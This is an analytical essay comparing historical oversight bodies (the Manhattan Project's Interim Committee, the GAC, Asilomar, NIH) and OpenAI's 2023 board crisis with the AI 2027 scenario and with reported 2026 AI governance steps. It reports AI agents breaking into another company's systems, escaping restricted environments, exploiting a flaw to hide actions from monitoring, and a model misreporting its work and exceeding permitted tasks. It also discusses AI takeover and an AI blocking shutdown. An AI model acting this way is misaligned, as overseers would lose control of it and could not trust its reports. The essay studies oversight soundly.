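Groves drafted the written order of 25 July, Stimson and General George Marshall approved it from the Potsdam conference in Germany, and General Thomas Handy signed it in Washington. It directed the air forces to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop further bombs as they became ready.

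The committee had recommended a war plant surrounded by workers' homes as the target, but the order named only cities. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge near the centre, and most of the large factories stood on the outskirts. The armed forces thus followed the committee's advice on speed and warning, which matched their plans, but paid little attention to its advice on the kind of target. This makes it hard to credit the committee with influence.

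The order also covered the second bomb, so Nagasaki needed no new decision from the President. On 10 August Truman had Marshall instruct Groves that nobody was to drop another bomb without the President's express authority. The rule that the president must personally approve each nuclear attack therefore began only after the two attacks on Japan.

### A moratorium without a law

The Asilomar organizers had no power to give orders, and the 1974 letter only requested a moratorium. No statute covered recombinant DNA, and the National Academy of Sciences, which had sponsored both, could not fine or close a laboratory. Biologists nonetheless observed the moratorium for the seven months between the letter and the conference.

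Several circumstances made it easier to comply with the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories yet had the enzymes, plasmids and skill to do them, and many leaders of those that did had signed the letter. A scientist who complied therefore had little reason to fear that the people asking for restraint would make a discovery first. The pause was also narrow and had an end in sight.

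Funders encouraged compliance, although those in the United States had not yet written any rules. The letter asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and prepare guidelines, and NIH did so. A biologist who broke the moratorium would soon have had to ask NIH for more money. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told the scientists it employed to stop the experiments. Breaking the moratorium in secret would also have been nearly pointless, because biologists earn credit by publishing, and a paper has to describe an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it. *Science* and *Nature* had both printed the letter, and their editors were unlikely to welcome a paper that ignored it.

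The moratorium would not have restrained someone who didn't want to publish. A military laboratory could have ignored it without losing grants or reputation, and the Soviet programme was already secret. The academic biologists' compliance in 1974 is good evidence of how a small, open profession behaves, but poor evidence of how a company would behave if it kept its best system to itself, as OpenBrain does.

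### NIH makes the rules a condition of grants

The 1976 NIH guidelines brought the Asilomar recommendations closer to law. They kept the four containment levels and the requirement for weakened bacteria and plasmids in some experiments. They also required institutions that took NIH money for the work to set up a committee to review their laboratories' precautions, and required researchers to certify that they would comply. NIH could withhold or withdraw the grant from anyone who did not comply.

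Private companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own research. Congress never extended them to everyone, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance in early 1977. By then its council had halted the riskier experiments for several months and a panel of local citizens had studied the question. Unlike the organizers at Asilomar, the city could enforce its decision on people who disagreed.

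In the same period a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the federal rules. A team led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman was racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977 it used the plasmid pBR322, which NIH's advisers had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood its status. They destroyed the copies they had made, repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid, and announced their success in May. Most people learned of the breach only in September, when *Science* reported it, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter that November. NIH did not take away the laboratory's grants.

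The breach posed little danger, since NIH certified the same plasmid a few months later. But it showed that NIH's authority depended in practice on researchers and their universities reporting problems, and these researchers had a discovery to protect. The agency also had little reason to punish an admired laboratory severely over paperwork and timing.

NIH did use its power in a more serious case. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells carrying recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. He lost some of his federal funding and resigned as department chair. By then, breaking the rules could damage a scientist's career through lost funding, whereas defying the 1974 letter could have done so only through colleagues' disapproval.

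### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its board an unusually strong legal position. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. Nobody seriously disputed that the four had the right to remove him.

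Altman was back by the following Tuesday night. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and Brockman, and then to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who had voted for the removal, also signed it. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the sale had collapsed. Three of the four directors left the board. In March 2024 a law firm hired to review the affair found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

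The board, a small group with full legal authority, gave an order, and the people who had to live with it reversed the result in five days. The board's power depended on employees continuing to work for the company, and they could plausibly refuse because another company would give them the same salary and nearly the same work. The directors did not accept the destruction of the company, which was the only way they could have won.

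In *AI 2027* the White House faces much the same threat over OpenBrain's chief executive and gives in before trying to replace him. The government has much stronger tools than OpenAI's board had, including the contract and the Defense Production Act. But *AI 2027* supposes in a footnote that using the act against unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", and that the government might have to bring them in and buy them off.

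The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could not function without its staff in 2023, while OpenBrain depends far more on Agent-4 than on its researchers. A walkout would therefore hurt OpenBrain less. The White House's retreat is easier to believe if it fears a scandal or the loss of the alignment team, the few people who know how to monitor Agent-4. Losing them would have been a disaster for anyone hoping to stop the system.

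An order to shut down an AI system also depends on fewer people than an order to remove a company's chief executive. Altman's removal could work only if hundreds of employees kept working under someone else, whereas a handful of engineers could use OpenBrain's emergency shutdown system. But an AI that handles the company's security might stop them. AI 2027 compares the human employees' relationship to the AIs with the board's relationship to OpenBrain. A board learns most of what it knows from the managers it supervises, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors complained about the information they were getting from Altman.

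### Who paused OpenAI's training in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these steps to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety rules. It describes the pause as OpenAI's own decision and names no person or committee behind it.

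The same announcement contained a standing rule for smaller stops. When automated monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to continue, whereas AI 2027's committee leaves Agent-4 running while its critics try to prove their case. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored systems. OpenBrain uses 1% of its total computing power for monitoring. The two percentages have different bases, but the gap is still large.

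A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and some escaped, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more flaws from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws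 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Compliance in the bomb and bacteria cases depended on people, whereas here it also depends on AI systems staying within the limits people set.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. In tests it had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done, and had gone beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these reasons publicly, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Jain's explanation doesn't make clear who made the decision.

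Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Under these rules, Altman or his delegate could have refused to pause, and could have released GPT-6.1 Astra unless the board stopped him.

The board's main instrument is its Safety and Security Committee, which had four members in late 2025. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit, they required it to keep this committee under the nonprofit. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can demand safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow that release. The agreement published by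 the California Attorney General (2025) also gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board without being a member. Fortune (2025) reported a formal promise that safety decisions would come before financial ones. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) thinks the most important concession is the directors' duty to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, because it bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests.

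These terms give the committee real power to order, though mostly to block. It can stop a launch by withholding approval, but nothing in the terms lets it force a launch on unwilling executives. Nobody has shown that it used its power in 2026. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

The explicit power to halt also concerns releases, but OpenBrain has not released Agent-4. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover internal use, which the company may approve if the remaining risk is acceptable. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts in most complex projects and can evade monitoring too weak to reliably rule out evasion. Agent-4 would fit that description well. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects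 them to change, so the rule a future committee needs might still be a draft. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which gives it a chance to object but not a clear right to rewrite the rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of promises. It describes four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to check them again. An independent committee of the company's board is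 to receive reports from both and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, so each company chooses its own auditors. A company that ignores the accord faces no fine or loss of licence. If it broke a public promise, customers or regulators might still accuse it under other laws of misleading them.

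Officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December and the companies agreed to a schedule, which is more specific than the September text. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" for the board committees to meet by 31 January.

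The White House could make the accord binding by attaching it to federal money, as NIH did with the biologists' recommendations. Federal agencies buy AI services, and a clause in their contracts could require the audits and let the government cancel if a company refused them. The clause would not bind companies that did not want the contracts, just as the 1976 guidelines did not bind private industry. By early December 2026 the White House had announced dates but no such penalty.

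### Is there an Oversight Committee today?

According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump created the Force in early October under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. It is the real body closest to the government half of the scenario's committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal policy, consulting companies and other groups, and reporting within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Soon after starting work, the Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That instruction is useful, since NIH learned in 1977 how much it depended on such reports, but it doesn't give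 the Force a vote on what a company does next.

| Body | Members | What it can stop | What backs its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee in AI 2027 | Company leaders and officials | Internal use of Agent-4 | An amended government contract |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | Releases, with an approval right over other safety matters | Terms agreed with two state attorneys general |
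| Board committees under the accord | Independent directors at each company | Nothing specified | A voluntary promise |
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior federal officials | Nothing specified | The President's authority over federal agencies |

No body known in December 2026 gives both officials and company leaders a binding vote on a system in internal use. OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to say no, but it has no government members and its mandate mainly concerns releases. The Force includes officials but has no authority over any company. Crowell & Moring also mention a June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government examines advanced models before their public release, which also would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

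A government could combine these pieces fairly quickly. In AI 2027, the government does it in a month, during a scandal and with a contract already in place. A real government would find this harder with a company that had no such contract or could do without it. It would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, because seats on the committee would not give it engineers of its own who could run the system, or shut it down safely, if the company's staff walked out.

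## The argument that a rival will not stop

A body with the power to stop something may still refuse to, because someone else would carry on. Truman reasoned this way in his seven minutes with Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal in January 1950, and so do OpenBrain's executives in October 2027. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The rival is able to build it.
2. If we stop, the rival will not.
3. Coming second would be a disaster.
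4. Therefore we must continue.

The conclusion also assumes that continuing improves the chance of coming first and that coming first is less bad than coming second, though people who use the argument rarely say so. The second assumption hardly came up in 1949, because nobody thought an American hydrogen bomb would turn on the United States of its own accord. In AI 2027, the committee is arguing about whether that assumption is true.

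The atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany would build the weapon first, and many of its scientists joined for that reason. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, the day before the Interim Committee first met, and the committee went on to advise using the bomb against Japan, which nobody feared as an atomic rival. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, but the episode is a reason to doubt people who say they would stop if the other side did.

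### What the GAC replied

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described the case for the Super in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Its advocates thought the Soviet Union would eventually succeed in building one. In their view, if America did not build the weapon, it would at best be deliberately choosing to become a second-class power, and at worst doing the equivalent of surrendering.

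The majority of the General Advisory Committee accepted that the Soviets might succeed, but thought it "by no means certain" that they would do so within a decade. They underestimated the Soviets, who tested a true hydrogen bomb six years later. Most American scientists had guessed better in 1945, when they expected a Soviet fission bomb to take four or five years. The first Soviet fission test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. According to York, many officials had forgotten that estimate or never heard it, so the Soviet test of 1949 greatly surprised them.

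The majority answered the claim that the Soviets would not stop by writing that an American programme would "not prove a deterrent" to a Soviet one. If Moscow was going to build the Super whatever Washington did, an American Super could not prevent a Soviet one, so it had to be worth having even if both sides had one.

The General Advisory Committee thought that coming second would not be a disaster, because if the Soviets used a Super, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". A country can deter an attack without matching the attacker's weapon, as long as it can do unbearable damage in return. If so, a rival's refusal to stop is no reason to hurry. The committee's reasoning is weaker on politics, because it hardly discussed whether allies and voters might have lost their resolve if only Moscow had the larger bomb, even if retaliation would have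 worked.

### A pledge that a test would reveal

Fermi and Rabi, the GAC's minority, thought the United States should at least ask the Soviets to stop. They wanted the President to say it was wrong to begin developing the Super, and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

Fermi and Rabi answered the objection that Stalin might sign and cheat by arguing that, even without inspectors, other countries could very probably detect an advanced programme when it reached a test. They relied on the GAC's finding that nobody could be sure of a design without exploding it. A cheat could do the theory in secret, but would have to test the weapon before he could trust it. American aircraft had just collected radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 within days of the explosion. If a cheat did test, the United States could still retaliate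 with its fission bombs.

The pledge therefore required very little trust. Its weakness was that a country could finish everything short of the test and then move quickly. Something similar happened after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviets abruptly resumed with a long series they had evidently prepared in advance. The Americans knew at once, as Fermi and Rabi would have predicted, but they were less ready to test. Nobody can tell how Moscow would have answered in 1949, because Truman never made the offer.

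### York's comparison of the two programmes

York could look back on both programmes in 1975, by which time the government had declassified almost all of the GAC's report. The main tests in his account were these:

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1951 | United States | George and Item | – | Experiments with small amounts of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true superbomb design, using liquid deuterium |
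| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large bomb using fission alone |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | A few hundred kilotons | Much fissile metal igniting a little fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb suitable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Small fission bomb igniting a large fusion explosion |

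A megaton is the energy of a million tons of high explosive, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons. York did not count Joe 4 as a superbomb because it was probably smaller than King and its design could not be scaled up without limit. By his count, the Americans had a superbomb three years before the Soviets.

He then supposed that the United States had followed the GAC's advice and the Soviets had ignored American restraint. The United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and would have had something like King by late 1952. When the Soviets exploded Joe 4 in August 1953, they would have matched but not exceeded the damage that one American bomb could do. The test would have shocked Washington into starting its own crash programme.

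If that programme had gone at the speed of the real one, the United States would have exploded its own Mike in April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because by 1953 there were better computers, results from the 1951 experiments and wider political support, so he put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956. Even if the Soviets had kept to their real date of November 1955, which York called his "worst plausible" case, the Americans would have been at most about five months behind. That gap would have meant little, because turning one successful test into many usable bombs takes a long time, and America had the greater capacity to produce them.

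York thought another outcome more likely. Soviet physicists learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues. York guessed that without Mike they would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to build a superbomb, and the United States would have built one first. In his best case, the delay would have been long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, to agree on a ban. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought it worth a small risk. He concluded that the common belief that following the GAC would have led to disaster was "almost surely wrong".

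York's dates are solid, but the American half of his alternative history is a guess. Teller and Ulam found the design behind Mike while Teller's group was finishing calculations for the George test, which was a response to the Soviet atomic test. A less urgent programme might have missed the idea for years. York also knew that the Soviets would take almost six years. Nobody could know that in January 1950, and Truman had to allow for the possibility that they would be faster.

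### Sakharov and Stalin

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was under way before Truman announced the American one. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on the bomb in 1948 and that year proposed the layered design that the Soviets later exploded as Joe 4. Soviet intelligence had also received early American ideas about the Super from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet government formally ordered the work in late February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which may have hastened the order.

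In his *Memoirs* (1990), Sakharov wrote that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet bomb project. He thought that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken restraint for a trick or for a sign of weakness or stupidity. Sakharov was writing decades later, and in 1949 he was a young physicist who did not attend Stalin's meetings. But he knew the project and its leaders far better than any American did, and his account fits Stalin's conduct elsewhere.

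Sakharov's account also weakens York's suggestion about fallout. After the Mike test, he and a colleague collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of the American bomb, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

If Sakharov was right, York's best case was even less likely than York supposed, at least until Stalin died in March 1953. Sakharov's view weakens York's main conclusion much less, because that conclusion already assumes that the Soviets would have carried on. The two men disagree about whether the Soviets would have stopped, but York argues that the United States, with a large fission stockpile in reserve, could have safely waited to find out.

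### Why the argument was weaker at Asilomar

The biologists of 1974 also had rivals, but coming second meant losing a discovery or a prize. No general told the Asilomar organizers that national survival depended on cloning genes, and they had left weapons off the agenda.

Rival biology laboratories could also see much of each other's work. They went to the same meetings, exchanged bacteria and plasmids, and hired each other's students. A group that broke the moratorium would have had to hide its work from people who knew what to look for, and publishing the results would have exposed it. The rivals did stop, and each laboratory had good reason to think that the others had.

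The Asilomar organisers could not know that the Soviet government had begun a secret effort in the early 1970s to apply the new molecular biology to weapons. Under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, scientists worked on making disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This broke the biological weapons treaty, which Moscow had joined. Western governments understood the scale of the work only after one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The work was harder to detect than a bomb test, which throws radioactive debris into the atmosphere, because a fermenter full of bacteria looks much like a vaccine factory.

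President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. The Soviets continued theirs in secret for about two decades, and America came to no evident harm. This was mainly because Nixon still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the GAC had made the same argument about giving up the Super. It was also partly luck, since nobody used the Soviet weapons, though an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people.

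### A lead of two months

In AI 2027, the company's leaders fear that a pause by the United States alone could hand China the lead in AI and with it "control over the future". China is able to compete, since by August 2027 DeepCent is running the stolen Agent-2 and its AI systems speed up its research 10 times, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The committee also assumes that China would refuse to stop, but this is much less clear. China expects to lose the race, so it wants an arms control treaty and has been asking for talks, which the Americans have turned down.

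York's reassurance about coming second applies only partly to AI 2027. He could ignore a gap of a few months because factories would need years to turn a tested design into an arsenal. OpenBrain can run a new system on hundreds of thousands of computers as soon as training finishes, so a few months could decide the outcome. America would still have nuclear weapons to fall back on, but officials in the story worry that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, which it might do by making submarines easy to find.

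America still has the advantage in production capacity. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power for AI and DeepCent has 10%. By August the White House has a plan to transfer the trailing American companies' datacentres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%. A committee member who knew of the plan could have argued in October that America could lose its two-month lead and OpenBrain would still have five times DeepCent's computing power. *AI 2027* has America recover this way in the slowdown branch.

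Going faster also helps the rival. York believed the Mike test had shown the Soviets what to look for. DeepCent has stolen a whole model, and its spies have passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. OpenBrain has caught the last spy by the time of the vote, so this leak has slowed, but China already has much of the work behind the lead the committee wants to protect.

The larger difference is that Agent-4 may itself be hostile. In an invented example, an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and defeat by China as a loss of 50. Continuing with Agent-4 has a 30% chance of leading to a takeover and otherwise wins the race, so the expected loss is 30. If OpenBrain stops and DeepCent is certain to win with a system just as likely to be hostile, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. Stopping is worse in this case because the world runs the same risk of takeover and America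 also loses the race. This is the strongest form of the rival argument, and pointing out that Agent-4 is dangerous does not answer it.

But suppose stopping gives OpenBrain time to build a safer system, with only a 5% chance of takeover. If *q* is the chance that DeepCent wins before that system is ready, the expected loss from stopping is 65*q* + 5(1 − *q*). This is less than the expected loss of 30 from continuing when *q* is below about 42%. If Agent-4's chance of takeover is 50% instead of 30%, and DeepCent's system is equally risky, stopping is better when *q* is below about 64%.

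A rival's refusal to stop therefore justifies continuing only if the rival would also win before the cautious side could safely resume. That depends on the size of the lead, how fast safety research goes and how much computing power each side has. The committee in AI 2027 hears estimates only of the lead. The slowdown branch is optimistic, since OpenBrain's safer system arrives in time.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

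On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them. The employees accept that a company or country cannot easily stop alone, because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

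The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the open letter and much of the reaction to it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By one early count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google's had signed. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, another signatory at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

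Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement too soft. It opens with the claim that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and engineers who disagreed that way about a bridge would close it. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could hold back a system that improves itself. Mowshowitz agreed with part of this but defended the vague wording because it let people with very different fears sign the same request. That is probably true, but people who agree only that they may need a brake have not agreed on when to use it, and that question divided the Oversight Committee.

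Others objected to slowing down at all. Eleven days before the statement, David Sacks, whom Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, cited the strength of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as a reason not to burden American companies with approval procedures. He wanted "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared instead that concentrated control would weaken America and give power to a few gatekeepers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Their objection would stand even if China agreed by treaty to slow down.

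China's conduct in 2026 gave Sacks some support. Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down, according to Hajdari (2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*), and in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a widely used ranking. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI, not to achieve AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). If he is right, the United States is partly racing a competitor with a different goal. Chan was describing officials, though, and the founders of some Chinese AI companies openly say that AGI is their aim.

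### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

A pledge to slow down AI would need a way to detect violations, just as Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge relied on radioactive debris to reveal a bomb test. Training a leading model is similarly hard to hide, because it takes a great many specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. A small team can improve methods in an ordinary office, so that work would be harder to detect, as the Soviet bacteria were.

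Most proposals therefore start with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered several methods for the two countries in their scenario, from spying to tamper-resistant devices attached to each chip. The simplest was for inspectors to confirm that the chips are switched off, which is reliable but very expensive. They accepted that both sides would hide some chips, but a secret site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed, which would be tolerable in a short pause but dangerous in a long one.

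Sceptics say the technology for monitoring a slowdown is not ready. They argue that governments will refuse monitoring that exposes their companies' secrets, and that the devices meant to protect those secrets cannot yet withstand a determined state, which might extract their encryption keys or use lasers to alter the data inside a chip. A slowdown would therefore have to wait for years of research. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that people can do the monitoring instead. Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies, with permission to question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the computers each side had declared, and check satellite pictures and electricity use.

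They admit that their plan would expose trade secrets, but argue that the loss would be small because spies can already steal most of them. This argument is more persuasive for the country that is behind than for the one that is ahead, and an American president would have to justify to voters letting Chinese inspectors read OpenAI's messages. The inspectors would also rely on the companies' own monitoring systems. Outside evaluators had found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's system, so a company could comply honestly and still pass on an incomplete record.

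Arms control offers some guidance about what governments will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, in which the Soviets would allow three on-site inspections a year, the Americans wanted seven, and the two sides never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They went on testing underground, where it was harder to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. American and Soviet inspectors did not begin checking each other's missile sites until 1988. Choussat and Khoja rightly cite those inspections as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but they began 25 years after the 1963 talks.

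The Oversight Committee had about a month. A treaty could have helped it only if inspectors were already in place, which is why the Washington think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures in advance. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

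In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An incident channel would let one government warn the other that a system had escaped, but neither could use it to check whether the other had stopped training the next one.

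## How often the decisions were reversed, and how fast

A committee's decision to let work continue because a rival won't stop may still be safe if somebody changes it once better evidence arrives. The protection this gives depends on who can change the decision, how long they take and what they can still undo by then.

A committee can reverse its own decision, a superior can overrule it, or the people who enforce the decision can relax it gradually. A superior can act within minutes but may know less about the subject than the committee. Gradual relaxation takes years, but people can check the results of one step before taking the next.

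| Decision | What became of it | Kind of reversal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee: use the bomb without warning | Members confirmed it on 21 June 1945 | None | – |
| Interim Committee: tell the Soviets nothing before the first use | Members changed their advice on 21 June 1945 | By the body itself | 3 weeks |
| GAC: no all-out effort on the Super | Truman ordered the work to go on | By a superior | 93 days |
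| Asilomar organizers: halt the riskier experiments | The organizers and their conference ended the halt | By the body itself | 7 months |
| Asilomar organizers: contain most experiments | NIH loosened the rules | Gradual relaxation | Began after nearly 4 years |

### What the Interim Committee changed

On 31 May 1945 Byrnes proposed pushing ahead with nuclear research and production as fast as possible while trying to improve relations with Russia. The minutes that Galison and Bernstein quote record general agreement. Within a week Stimson told Truman that the committee wanted to say nothing to the Soviets until the first bomb had fallen on Japan.

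The Scientific Panel then argued for telling the main allies beforehand, and on 21 June the committee changed its position and agreed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, members concluded that Truman should mention the new kind of weapon when he went to Berlin in July, and Stimson later suggested telling Stalin that it could become a force for peace with proper agreements. On 24 July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without calling it atomic or proposing an agreement. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

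This change of advice was easy for the members to make, since it did not delay the bomb. At the same meeting they kept their advice to use it without warning, which would have been much harder to change. On 19 July Bush and Conant brought a tentative plan for some form of international control through the United Nations, but the Interim Committee put off this larger question until after the Potsdam conference, when all the members could attend. Conant suggested 2 August for the next meeting, four days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

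Bard was the only member who asked in writing for a different decision on the warning. In *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (1945), he proposed that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives after the July conference, describe Russia's position and the new weapon, and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to give about the emperor. Bard conceded that nobody could judge the plan's chances and thought the only way to find out was to try it. His colleagues had treated the same uncertainty as a reason not to try a demonstration.

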